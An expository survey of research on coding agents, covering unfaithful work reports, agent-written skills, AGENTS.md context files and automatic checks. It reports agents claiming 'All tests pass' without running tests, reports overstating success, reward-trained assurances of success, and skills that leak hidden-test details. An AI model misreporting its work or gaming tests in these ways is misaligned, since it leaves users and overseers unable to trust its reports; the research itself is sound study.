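Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims the logs supported, but the measure failed validation. In a sample of 99 claims, a model judged 67% to be supported, while hand coding found support for only 36%. One unsupported claim was "All tests pass", from a session in which the agent had searched the test files but never run a test. Agreement between the model and the hand coding was low, with a kappa of 0.185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the researchers draw no conclusion from the model's overall estimate that 35.3% of claims were unsupported. The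 hand-coded figure can't be used as an overall estimate either, because they chose the sample to include each kind of verdict, not to represent all claims.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) hand-checked 435 reports from the same collection of sessions and found that 162 (37%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In a separate set of claims that agents retracted after users challenged them, 69% overstated the success of the work. Users may be especially likely to discover and challenge such claims, so the share among all false claims could be lower.

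An agent sometimes gives a false report because it has not noticed a fault, rather than because it is withholding what it knows. In one session, an agent repairing a database said that its change would ensure that the necessary tables existed, but its code discarded every command that would have created them. The agent found this fault only after the user restarted the server, saw the same errors and objected, so better reporting could not have revealed it earlier.

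Rewards can also distort reports. Yang and colleagues cite a model that was trained to predict tool outputs and learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. A judging model scored these predictions higher, although they were no more accurate.

### Evidence from inside the model

Introspection here means a model's access to its own internal state beyond the text in front of it. The study by Xu and colleagues found little sign of it. The copy of the agent scored only 0.9 points higher than a fresh model given the same record, so both could have answered by reading. But the questions also came from that record, so the test had little chance of revealing anything the agent knew beyond it.

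Researchers can look for such knowledge in a model's activations, the numbers that its layers produce as it processes text. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, simple classifiers used activations to predict whether a model was about to call a tool. Their predictions correlated with the model's actual choices at 0.4 or higher across many layers of nearly every model. Yin and colleagues trained similar classifiers to distinguish correct responses from ones that invented tools. These were much weaker, with about 64% accuracy in the later layers, compared with 50% for guessing.

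Information that a classifier can find in a model's activations may not influence what the model does. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tests this by changing either a model's written reasoning or the activations that represent its beliefs about the task. Changing the activations affected which actions the model preferred much less than changing the reasoning did, even where a classifier could easily read the beliefs from the activations. An agent could therefore act as if it had a fact even when its activations indicate that the fact is missing.

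## Can agents write the guidance they need?

Another way to test what an agent knows about its own gaps is to have it write guidance for a fresh copy of itself, which requires judging what the copy will lack. On the login task, the copy wouldn't need an explanation of refresh tokens, which it learned about in training, but a sentence about the reporting job that reuses one token for a month could keep the change from failing. Much of the research concerns skills, which are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can load for a class of tasks. Agents can also draft a repository's AGENTS.md file.

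Measuring whether an agent's guidance helps a copy of that agent is an indirect test of whether the agent can judge what it lacks. The guidance helps only if the writer knows or discovers the missing fact, realises that the copy needs it and states it correctly, and the copy then opens the guidance and follows it. Of these steps, only realising what the copy needs is self-assessment, so poor results can have other causes.

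### Skills written by people and by agents

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much skills help agents. The June 2026 version has 87 tasks from eight fields. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, skills written by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. In software engineering, the gain was 11.6 points.

In one task, agents had to use river flow records to find the places most at risk of flooding. Without a skill, they improvised statistical methods and passed 1.9% of the time. With the human-written skill, which specified the statistical distribution that the US Geological Survey uses for this purpose, they passed 68.5% of the time. People also misjudge what agents need. Human-written skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, in some cases by steering the agent towards a more elaborate procedure than the task required.

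In three setups, agents also wrote their own skills.

| Setup | No skills | Agent-written skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% (−8.1) | 61.2% (+18.2) |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% (−11.3) | 66.5% (+19.7) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% (−11.5) | 60.8% (+24.8) |

Reviewers admitted only tasks that they expected a skill to make much easier, which favours the human-written skills. This bias doesn't explain why the agents did worse with their own skills than with none.

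### Two sessions, four causes

Testing the agent-written skills took two sessions. In the first, an agent read the task and inspected its environment, then wrote skills for a fresh agent without solving the task. Its only aid was Anthropic's skill-creator, a skill about writing skills. In the second, the fresh agent attempted the task with those skills but without the first agent's reasoning. Claude Code ran both sessions back to back in the same sandbox and wrote new skills for every trial. Codex and Gemini CLI wrote skills once per task and reused them in all trials.

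Li and colleagues audited a small number of runs, which they chose mostly because the results with and without the skills differed sharply. The most common problem was that solvers ignored the guidance. In 10 of 12 audited runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the solver never listed, read or mentioned the skills.

In Claude Code, writing the skill sometimes kept the agent from completing the task. One task asked for a 3D model in a different file format. The agent writing the skill produced and checked a correct conversion but saved it only in a temporary folder, because it was told not to solve the task. The run ended before the agent finished writing the skill. Claude passed this task both with no skill and with the human-written one.

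The clearest success came from what Li and colleagues call leakage. For a web page whose layout kept shifting, the writer listed the faulty components, the labels that the hidden tests would look for and the order in which to make the fixes. The solver passed every time with these notes and never with the human-written skill, which gave general advice. A developer might welcome such specific notes, but they amount to an answer key for one task and show little about whether the agent can write a reusable procedure.

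The remaining cause was confident error, and the best example concerns units. The task was to calculate the mass of a scanned object from an STL file, a common format for 3D shapes that records coordinates but not their units. The agent-written skill described it as a "critical gotcha" that the coordinates were in millimetres, and its script applied a thousandfold conversion. With invented figures, suppose the object has a volume of 5,000 in the file's units and a density of 8 grams per cubic centimetre:

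- If the units are centimetres, the mass is 5,000 × 8 = 40,000 grams.
- If they are millimetres, the volume is 5 cubic centimetres and the mass is 5 × 8 = 40 grams.

In both audited trials, the solver ran the script without questioning the conversion. It did everything else correctly but submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of about 1,000. The human-written skill included a warning against assuming millimetres. Ten days after these runs, the benchmark's maintainers changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well. The same answer would now pass, so the scores of zero make the mistake look worse than it was. But the agent-written skill presented one of two defensible readings as a fact, which gave the solver no reason to check it.

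### How much of the deficit is poor self-assessment?

Solvers' failure to open the skills probably explains little of the 8 to 11.5 point drop. An unopened skill has no effect, which can explain why the skills didn't help Codex and Gemini, but not why both scored more than 11 points lower than they did without skills. Writing the skills can't have taken effort away from the tasks in those setups either, because it was finished before the trials began. A few trials were missing, and if they were counted as failures, they could account for about one point of the drop for Codex and three for Gemini. Solvers may have opened the skills more often in the runs outside the audit and followed bad advice, but the audit is too small to tell. The comparison for Claude is also flawed because the runs with agent-written skills used a higher effort setting than the runs without skills.

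An earlier version of SkillsBench, from February 2026, reported an average loss of only 1.3 points across five setups, ranging from a loss of 5.6 to a gain of 1.4. It used older models and a simpler design, in which the agent wrote down the relevant procedures and then solved the task itself. The agent did not have to anticipate what a fresh copy would lack, and no copy had to find the file. If agents mostly wrote down what they would have done anyway, the result would be near zero. The larger deficit in June is therefore probably due in large part to the two-session setup, and Li and colleagues caution that it reflects problems of discovery and interference as well as the quality of the skills.

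The agents' failure to match the human-written skills is also weak evidence about self-assessment. An agent that doesn't know which distribution hydrologists use cannot put it in a skill, even if it knows that it lacks this knowledge. The records of the February runs are better evidence. Some agents recognised that a task needed specialist knowledge but wrote advice as vague as "use pandas for data processing" (pandas is a Python library for tables). On manufacturing and finance tasks, agents often failed to recognise the need and used general-purpose methods. That is poor self-assessment, but the paper gives no figure for how often it happened.

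### Where generated skills did better

Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*. They tested 13 models on 382 workplace tasks covering 22 skills. Each skill had a handcrafted version, adapted from public sources, and a version drafted by a leading model. Twelve of the 13 models did better with the generated skills than with the handcrafted ones. On average, models fully solved 34.1% of the tasks with no skill, 34.1% with the handcrafted skills and 36.8% with the generated ones.

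Much of the difference from SkillsBench comes from the handcrafted skills, which added 16.6 points in that benchmark but nothing here. The ones here may have been too narrow, judging by the two versions of the database skill. The handcrafted version explains how to turn an unknown SQLite database into structured data and is useful for little else. The generated version is a broad reference on querying databases, with sections on combining tables, speeding up slow queries and choosing a Python library. A model also drafted 288 of the 382 tasks, and the tasks it tended to write may have matched the skills the other model tended to write.

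The writer's task was easier in this experiment than in SkillsBench. The researchers put the skill directly into the prompt, so the reader could not overlook it, and the reader answered in a single response without tools. Many of the readers were small models, which could benefit from a stronger model's general knowledge. The writer of a broad reference does not have to judge what a particular reader lacks. In software engineering, where the models probably knew most of the general advice already, the generated skills raised the success rate of six models, lowered that of six others and left one unchanged.

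Revision helped more. After Codex revised the handcrafted skills once, the average success rates of three Qwen models rose by 3.7 to 6.7 points, and all three models also improved in software engineering.

### Writing after trying the task

In SkillsBench, agents write their skills before anyone has attempted the task. *SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) lets them attempt related tasks first. The benchmark groups 180 tasks, including code repair and data processing, into families that share a procedure. An agent attempts three tasks from a family, and a separate call to a model turns the record of those attempts and the test results into a skill. The skill then stays unchanged while the agent attempts three harder tasks from the same family, which add distracting context, tempting shortcuts or a need to combine several skills.

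Averaged over ten models, success on the harder tasks changed as follows compared with having no skills.

| What the agent received | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Skill written before any attempt | −2.6 |
| Skill written after the first attempt, revised after failures | −2.6 |
| Skill updated after every attempt | +0.4 |
| Human-edited skill, never revised | −2.4 |
| Human-edited skill, updated after every attempt | +0.8 |
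| Condensed records of the earlier attempts, no skill | +2.9 |

Each model attempted 90 of the harder tasks, so a change of 2.6 points is two or three tasks. The human-edited skills are not a fair measure of human ability because the researchers deliberately left gaps in them. Still, skills revised after failures lowered the success rate for eight models and raised it for only one.

Agents did learn something from the earlier tasks. With skills revised after failures, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 48.9% of the original tasks on a repeat attempt, up from 38.9% without skills. On the harder tasks, its rate fell from 37.8% to 32.2%. The skills evidently captured what the original tasks needed rather than what the whole family had in common. The condensed records did better than any kind of skill, which suggests that the skill writers discarded details that later mattered. When the researchers required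 every update to include a script or reference file, the skill collections grew, but average success did not improve.

Agents do much better when they can keep testing a skill on the task it is for. In *CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote a skill and tried it, while a second, which could not see the skill, wrote tests for the output and explained any failures. When the output passed those tests, the benchmark's hidden tests showed only whether the skill had succeeded. After up to five such rounds, the pass rate on SkillsBench tasks reached 71.1%, 40.5 points higher than without skills and also higher than with human-written skills.

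That comparison favors the agents, since the human-written skills did not go through the same rounds of revision. According to *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), CoEvoSkills also gave the model that wrote the skills a background document from outside SkillsBench for each task. *AGL-SKILL* (Tsui, Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports that coding agents improved skills on all five benchmarks tried, provided they had a score to measure against. An agent with a score can find gaps in its guidance by seeing where the guidance fails, so it does not have to foresee them.

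### Guidance drawn from a repository

A company might instead have an agent read its codebase once and write skills for later agents. *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called SkillGenBench. Six models used five methods to write skills from repositories or long documents, and another model, MiniMax-2.5, used the skills to attempt 187 tasks. Using the same model for every attempt makes the skills easier to compare, but it also means that no model was tested with skills it had written itself.

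On the repository tasks, MiniMax succeeded in at least one of three tries 13.8% of the time without a skill. With generated skills, it averaged between 10.8% and 14.4%, depending on the method. On the document tasks, the rate was 23.4% without a skill and 21.4% to 25.0% with one. The margin of error for the overall results is about five points either way, so none of the methods clearly helped or hurt.

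Zhou and colleagues had confirmed that useful guidance was possible by checking that each task was solvable with a reference skill. They had refined those skills using test results that the competing methods never saw. On repository tasks where the reader produced an answer but failed, 53% of the failures came from missing dependencies or errors while running the code. The writers may have left out or misstated how to set up the software, which is often implicit in a repository's scripts and settings. Skills that looked thorough did not necessarily work better. The method with the best average results had the lowest overall score on an automatic check of the skills' contents.

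Agents' guidance can also be too specific. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* compares rules that agents derived from their own runs with rules that developers wrote to reduce wasted work. The agents produced 23 to 41 detailed rules for each setup, while the developers wrote seven general ones, such as stating a hypothesis before searching and rerunning tests only when something has changed. The developers' rules cut costs more consistently, by 8% to 42% in six of the eight setups.

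### Did the writer know, or fail to say?

When a skill omits a fact, it is usually unclear whether the writer lacked the fact or failed to see that the reader would need it. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) separates these two causes using 56 small text-based worlds whose hidden rules the experimenter knows. A 300-character note is enough to explain each world. The weakest model in the study reached the goal in 95.8% of attempts with such a note from the designer and in 0.6% without one.

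Eight agents then took turns. Each made one attempt and left a 300-character note for the next, which saw nothing else from earlier attempts. All six models learned less this way than when a single agent kept its full history over eight attempts. When the writer of each note could also read the records of every earlier attempt, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the worlds where the loss was greatest. The share of a world's facts included in GPT-6.1 Sol's notes rose from 24% to 47%.

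With more evidence, the same models wrote much better notes for the same kind of reader, so most of the loss came from what the models had not yet worked out. Instructions had little effect, even an instruction to keep a list of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open.

Some handover notes for coding agents include a similar list. The template in *Handoff Debt* (2026) has a field for remaining uncertainty, and the example entry is "whether the change preserves existing behavior". An agent could write that about the login change without giving its successor any reason to look for the reporting job. A full record of the agent's searches might be more useful, because the successor could see that the agent had not searched for other programs that refresh tokens.

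## When do repository context files help?

A context file reaches every agent that works in a repository, whereas a handover note reaches only one successor. The file is usually plain text and named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Developers keep it with the code, and the harness adds it to the model's context when a session starts. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of open-source projects, found that the median project's instructions are 818 words long. On average, about half of the statements are rules, 30% describe the project, and the rest are references such as commands.

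### What a file can add

A context file for the company with the login service might include these five lines:

| Line in the file | Could an agent find this in the repository? |
|---|---|
| The login service is in `services/auth`. | Yes, with one search |
| Test it with `make test-auth`. The full test suite takes 40 minutes. | The command, yes. The duration, only by waiting |
| The reporting job reuses one refresh token for a month. | Yes, if it thinks to look for other clients |
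| Payment kiosks may resend a refresh request with the old token. Ask the login team before changing this. | No |
| Store expiry times in local time. | It could find that this is out of date, because the code now uses universal time |

Only the fourth line contains a fact that an agent could not learn by reading the whole repository. The third is also useful, because an agent could easily overlook the job. Many harnesses have a command that tells the agent to explore the code and draft a context file. That draft could contain the first three lines but not the fourth.

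The way a harness loads a context file gives the file more authority than the code. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) documents that Claude Code inserts the file into a message directly after its own standing instructions, with a preamble telling the model to follow the file exactly. Codex uses the same kind of message without the emphatic preamble. Code reaches the model only as tool output, when the agent opens a source file.

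A large repository may have more context files in its subfolders. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agent systems, describes several that load a subfolder's file only when the agent reads something in that subfolder. With such a harness, a warning about the reporting job belongs in the login service's folder, because an agent that overlooked the job would never open the job's own folder and see a warning there.

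### Similar success at a higher cost

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested whether context files help agents complete tasks. It used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, which come from 11 popular Python repositories without context files, and 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had written one. The new set is called CTXBENCH and is unrelated to CONTEXTBENCH. Four models attempted each task once with no file and once with a file generated by the harness's recommended command. On CTXBENCH, they also attempted each task with the developers' own file.

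| Average change compared with no file | Generated file, SWE-bench Lite | Generated file, CTXBENCH | Developers' file, CTXBENCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | −0.5 points | −2 points | +2.4 points |
| Probability of a difference this large by chance | 87% | 37% | 21% |
| Steps per task | +2.5 | +3.9 | +3.3 |
| Cost per task | +20% | +23% | +19% |

None of the changes in success is statistically significant, but the developers' files significantly outperformed the generated ones, by about 4.4 points. The paper's introduction gives this advantage as 7%, which may be a relative difference. According to the paper's cost figures, developers' files raised the cost by an average of 19%, although the paper describes 19% as the largest increase. For GPT-5.2, the cost rose by 42%, from $0.38 to $0.54 per task.

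Gloaguen and colleagues have softened their conclusion since the first version of their paper. In the earlier abstract, which is still on their laboratory's website, they state that context files "generally reduce task success rates". In the latest version, they report only that the files do not generally improve success rates. Other researchers still repeat the older claim, including in *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (October 2026).

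The extra cost seems to come from agents following the instructions in the context files. With a context file, agents ran more tests, searched more and read more files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Some of that difference may be because the projects that use uv are also the ones that mention it.

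Descriptions of the repository's layout did not help agents find the right code. Eight of the 12 developer-written context files included such a description, as did nearly all the files that three of the four models generated. Yet agents with a context file took about as many steps to reach a file that needed changing as agents without one. GPT-5.1 mini took longer with a context file, partly because it searched for context files and reread them even though their contents were already in its prompt.

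Context files had limited room to raise success rates in this experiment. Each CTXBENCH task came with a detailed, model-written description that included the expected behaviour and a specification, whereas Kim and colleagues found that most real requests contain little more than a statement of the problem. The tests checked behaviour, so an agent would usually get no credit for following rules about naming or code style, which many developers write context files to enforce.

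### How a file can still save time

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, seem to have found the opposite effect on efficiency. They had Codex recreate 124 merged code changes from ten repositories, with and without the AGENTS.md file. With the file, median time fell from 99 to 70 seconds (29%), and median output fell from 2,925 to 2,440 tokens (17%).

The two studies measured different things. Most of an agent's tokens are input, and in the study by Lulla and colleagues, the median total token count was 1% higher with the context file. An agent can therefore write less and finish sooner without using fewer tokens overall. Lulla and colleagues also used small tasks, with at most 100 changed lines in five files, while the CTXBENCH changes averaged 119 lines and reached 1,973. They chose context files that covered conventions, structure and the project's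 purpose, so poor files had less chance to affect the result.

They did not measure whether the changes were correct, although they inspected 50 to check that the agent had made a real attempt. The agent could therefore have saved some of the time by making worse changes.

Chance may also explain part of the disagreement. The closest match between the studies is GPT-5.2 running in Codex with a developer's file. In Gloaguen and colleagues' data, the agent cost $0.54 ± $0.23 with the file and $0.38 ± $0.11 without it, so the ranges overlap. A developer writing for the Agentic AI Foundation reports that a twelve-line AGENTS.md seemed to make an agent 44% slower and 41% more expensive in a single comparison, but repeated runs did not support that conclusion.

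A single useful line in a context file can save an agent time without affecting whether it completes the task. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, observed this in opshin, a compiler whose AGENTS.md includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished 23% sooner. The comparison covers only five tasks and is not statistically significant, and Codex showed no such saving. Still, it illustrates how a context file could make an agent faster in one repository and slower in another, where the file mostly adds work.

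### Do agents fail for lack of skill or lack of facts?

Khatri (July 2026) mainly tested whether context files affect correctness. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks, and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted the same 15 plus two more. The tasks came from three Python repositories: opshin, pdm, and firebase-admin-python. Each agent attempted each task three times under each of three conditions.

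| Condition | Claude Code passed | Codex passed |
|---|---|---|
| No context file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Full file in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Pages on separate topics, opened when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The differences are well within what chance could produce. To find out why the files made no difference, Khatri examined four near-misses, in which the agent's code failed between one and four tests. In one opshin task, the agent knew which arguments the compiler should reject but connected the check incorrectly. In another, it wrote a complete optimisation with a bug. Khatri concluded that agents fail because they lack implementation skill rather than facts that a context file could supply.

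The study is too small to rule out a useful benefit. According to its own calculations, it would detect a 30-point improvement only 57% of the time, and it would need 120 to 200 tasks to detect a 10-point improvement reliably. Most tasks were also either so easy that an agent always passed or so hard that it always failed, so a context file had little chance to affect the result. More attempts at the same tasks would barely help.

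Khatri excluded very large repositories and tasks that needed credentials or outside services. The prompts described finished changes, each of which had to come with its own tests. These choices make the experiment repeatable, but they leave out many of the situations in which a missing fact would matter most, such as the login task, which depends on a partner company's kiosks and a running token database.

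The distinction between skill and facts is also less clear than it looks. One of the four near-misses, from firebase-admin-python, required the software to renew an access token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that waited for a failure and then retried. Khatri treats this as a poor design choice, but one line in a context file, such as "Renew tokens before they expire", could have settled it. Claude Code solved this task in two of three attempts without a context file, so it had the necessary skill.

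When a follow-up experiment repeated this task and the opshin task with the incorrectly connected check, the real AGENTS.md files never increased the number of passes. This shows that those files lacked what the agents needed, but a file containing the deciding fact might still have helped, since the experiment never tested one. Patel and colleagues came closer to testing this when they described a defect in advance, and agents then avoided it far more often. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that guidance refined over several rounds of trial tasks helped agents, while guidance generated in a single pass did not.

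Khatri's results are therefore good evidence that an ordinary context file seldom determines whether an agent can finish a self-contained task in a public Python project. They provide little evidence about private codebases with unwritten agreements.

### When the file contradicts the code

A context file can also supply a wrong fact. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, which reports the coherence-debt experiments, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) put a coding standard with ten rules in a repository whose existing code broke either four or all ten of them. For example, the standard might require amounts of money in whole cents while the code used decimal fractions, which can cause rounding errors. Across 39 trials with two harnesses, agents followed the standard wherever it conflicted with the code.

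Agents still followed the standard when it required the worse practice and the code showed the better one, even when this meant storing money as decimal fractions. The researchers reversed some trials in this way to test whether agents had followed the standard only because it described better programming.

In a second experiment, the existing code always showed the better practice, and only the standard varied. Each condition had ten trials of twelve tasks.

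| What the agent had | Decisions made the better way |
|---|---|
| A standard that agreed with the code | 100% |
| No standard, only the code | 33% |
| An outdated standard that demanded the worse practice | 0% |

An outdated standard was therefore worse than none. But the 33% also shows that agents often fail to copy a convention from the surrounding code, so a correct rule can be valuable even when an agent could have worked it out. The exact figures may not apply to an ordinary AGENTS.md, because the standard was a separate document and the tasks apparently told agents to reread it, which would have made them more likely to follow it.

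Xu and Wu avoided this problem by giving agents only a feature request and letting the harness load the context file as usual. They built 40 small Python projects in which the file specified one convention and the existing code used another. Agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%.

Claude Code mentioned the conflict between the context file and the code in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, but it usually followed the file and treated the code as wrong. Codex mentioned the conflict in only two of 80 runs. In 20 of the 80, it rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

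Xu and Wu attribute this to context files reaching the model as instructions, while code reaches it as tool output. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output to stop text hidden in a web page from taking control of an agent. The same ranking leads models to favor an outdated instruction over the code that disproves it. To test this explanation, they added a sentence to the user's personal instruction file telling agents to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree. Agents then followed the code in 91.4% of choices, reported the conflicts in every run and never rewrote existing code.

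The sentence can mislead an agent when the file is more current than the code. The experiment could not reveal this because the file was the outdated source in every project. Suppose the company has just decided to store all expiry times in universal time, and most of its code still uses local time. The new rule in the file is correct, but an agent given this sentence would copy the old code.

Agents follow context files less consistently in everyday work. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria et al. (2026) checked agents' commits in real projects against each project's instructions. The average compliance rate was 66.0% for GitHub Copilot, 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex. Failures were concentrated in instructions that agents almost never followed. Compliance was 49.2% for rules about testing, lower than for rules about how to write code.

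The controlled experiments tested only conventions for newly written code, which agents can follow as they write. Real files also contain rules about testing and workflow, and real sessions can be longer. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites research in which agents followed instructions less well as a session went on. Agents therefore may not follow a rule in a context file, and *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that nothing in the file shows when an agent has ignored it.

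### When a command or path is out of date

Outdated context files are common. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* cites research in which a checker flagged references to missing code in the context files of 23.0% of 356 public repositories. Unlike an outdated convention, an outdated path will usually lead an agent that uses it to a missing file or folder.

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studied three real lines from instruction files that became wrong when developers moved code. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed bugs with each line left as it was, corrected or deleted, across 732 runs.

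| Outdated line | Runs that used the old path | After correcting the line | After deleting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| The location of some code | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whichever version of the context file they had. The third line did no harm because none of the tasks required the code it described. Agents used the other two lines when a task involved the code those lines described, but they seldom mentioned that the path came from the context file.

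The outdated test command caused the most worrying failure. It pointed to a folder that no longer existed, so it ran no tests, but the harness recorded a success because of how the agents had shortened the output. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with this command, the first check of its fix ran no tests. Sonnet later recovered every time, using about two extra tool calls.

Correcting the command removed those extra calls, but deleting it did not, because Sonnet then had to work out how to run the tests. Deleting the steps for adding a component also left some agents guessing the old folder from the code's structure.

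No agent corrected a context file in any of the 732 runs. Of the 133 runs that used an old path, only 21 ended with a report that mentioned the problem, and none of those reports suggested fixing the file. The agents' task was to fix a bug, so leaving the file alone was defensible, but the next agent would encounter the same mistake.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Facts like the payment kiosk agreement would improve a context file the most, but they are also the least likely to be in one. Some practitioners interviewed by Lyu and colleagues recorded such knowledge, including recurring pitfalls, historical constraints and conventions, in project rules, troubleshooting guides or skills. In the follow-up survey, this practice received an effectiveness rating of 83.8%, about the same as having agents pause to ask a person. One interviewee reported reconstructing project knowledge from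 records of past work.

Their experience is also a reason not to write everything down in one place. Several teams kept the initial context short and supplied more as the task required, a practice rated 73.1%. These ratings, too, are only opinions, and 15 of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies.

People may not write something down unless they realise that an agent will need it. The login team may have known about the kiosks for so long that nobody thinks to mention them. The team might first discover the omission when an agent's change breaks the kiosks, or when an agent notices the unexplained thirty-second delay and asks about it.

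### What to include, correct and remove

Observed mistakes are a better guide to what belongs in the file than an agent's guess about what it will need. According to *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), Anthropic's documentation recommends adding to the file when the agent repeats a mistake, when a code review reveals something the agent should have known, or when a developer types the same correction again. *Codified Context* (2026), which describes the documentation for one complex codebase, similarly advises, "If you explained it twice, write it down". Neither source tests this advice in a controlled experiment, though the gains from refining guidance through trial tasks are consistent with it.

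On this basis, the company should keep the lines about the kiosks and the reporting job. It should also keep the test command with its warning about the full suite, because almost every task needs tests and the warning could save 40 minutes. The file should also include conventions that agents have failed to copy from the code. The company can remove the location of the login service, which an agent can find with one search, and any general description of the folders. A generated file needs the same editing before anyone commits it, because it will mostly contain things an agent has just found for itself.

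The line about local time needs correcting. Deleting it would stop agents from following the wrong rule, but they might still not copy universal time from the code, just as agents without a standard often missed the better practice. Deletion makes more sense when nobody knows the correct rule.

The kiosk line will be the hardest to keep accurate. If the partner company replaces its kiosks, nothing in the repository will show that the warning is out of date, and agents will keep preserving a thirty-second allowance that nobody needs. The line does name the login team, so a developer who doubts it knows whom to ask.

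## How much can automatic checks make up for?

A line in a context file helps only if the agent reads it and follows it. An automatic check is a program that inspects the agent's work and prints an error if the work breaks a rule. Somebody still has to write the rule into the check, but the agent doesn't have to remember the rule or know that it exists. On the login task, an agent that has never come across the reporting job can't ask about it, but a test that runs the job would fail, and the agent would see which job broke. The bug-finding prompt, by contrast, depended on the model's own ability to spot faults.

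### What each kind of check can reveal

| Check | What it compares | Gap it could reveal on the login task |
|---|---|---|
| Type checker | Each use of a function with the function's definition | A file the agent never opened calls `revoke_token` without a newly required argument |
| Linter | Source code with a list of forbidden patterns | The company bans writing tokens to the log |
| Test | What the code does with what somebody expects | The reporting job fails at its second refresh |
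| Architecture rule | The imports between modules with a list of permitted ones | Only the login service may use the module that writes to the token database |

None of these checks would currently reveal the agreement about the payment kiosks. A test could do so by sending the same refresh request twice within thirty seconds and requiring both to succeed, but someone who knew about the kiosks would have to write it.

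Many harnesses can run a check automatically at a fixed point, such as after every edit. *TellOnce* (2026), which describes a system that turns users' corrections into checks, explains that a check before a tool call can block the call, while a check afterwards can only give feedback. Feedback is enough for a bad import, because the agent can edit the file again, but it comes too late for a command that deletes customer data.

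### A forbidden import, from start to finish

Suppose the agent has found the reporting job and tries to repair it. The job now needs a new refresh token for each run, so the agent has it create one by importing `issue_token` from `auth.token_store`. The code works, but the agent has not seen the company's rule that only the login service may import that module. The rule exists because tokens created this way never appear in the security log.

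1. After the edit, the harness runs the import check, which finds the forbidden link between the reporting job and `auth.token_store`.
2. The check fails with the message "jobs/reporting must not import auth.token_store. Use get_access_token() from auth.client, which records each request."
3. The harness adds the message to the agent's context.
4. The agent replaces the import, calls `get_access_token()` and runs the check and the job's tests again. Both pass.

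The message gave the agent two facts it had not looked for: the rule and the approved route. A message reading only "forbidden import" would have given it just the rule, and the agent might then have searched for another way around the log.

A business policy can be just as important and leave no such trace. *Executable Code Knowledge* (Gao, 2026) gives the example of a function called `vip_large_order_discount`, which returns a 10% discount. Only VIP customers with orders above 100 are supposed to qualify, but the function checks neither condition. Suppose an agent building a new checkout page calls it for every order. The types match, the import is allowed and the page's tests pass, but every customer gets 10% off. The function's name hints at the policy but doesn't give the threshold, and no error prompts the agent to look for it.

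### Accounts from teams that built such checks

In a February 2026 article, Ryan Lopopolo of OpenAI describes a product for which Codex wrote all the code. The article, *Harness Engineering*, has the same title as the study of eleven agent systems. The team divided each business area into layers and allowed dependencies between them in only one direction. Linters and tests, which Codex also wrote, enforce this structure, and the linters' error messages include repair instructions. When documenting a rule isn't enough, the team turns it into a check.

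The article reports about 1,500 merged changes and a million lines of code in five months, and estimates that the work took a tenth of the usual time. It does not report how often the checks failed or compare the project with one that lacked them, so it shows that a team can work this way but not how much the checks contributed. The checks did not fully prevent code quality from declining. Codex copied poor patterns already in the repository, and the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up until they encoded more of their principles and had agents do regular repairs.

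In *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), the software developer Birgitta Böckeler describes rebuilding an internal dashboard with agents. She gave them hardly any written guidance, to see how well they would do with checks alone. One rule prohibited the code that contacts outside services from importing the code that coordinates it. According to Böckeler, the agent broke her import rules "a handful of times" and then used the error messages to correct itself. This is an observation from one project, with no exact count and no comparison.

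The wording of the checks' messages seemed to matter. The agent often raised the limit on a function's complexity instead of simplifying the function, and Böckeler later found that this check lacked the repair advice she had written for other checks. Some checks also had side effects. Limits on length led the agent to split code into useful smaller pieces, but in the web interface it then passed long lists of values between them.

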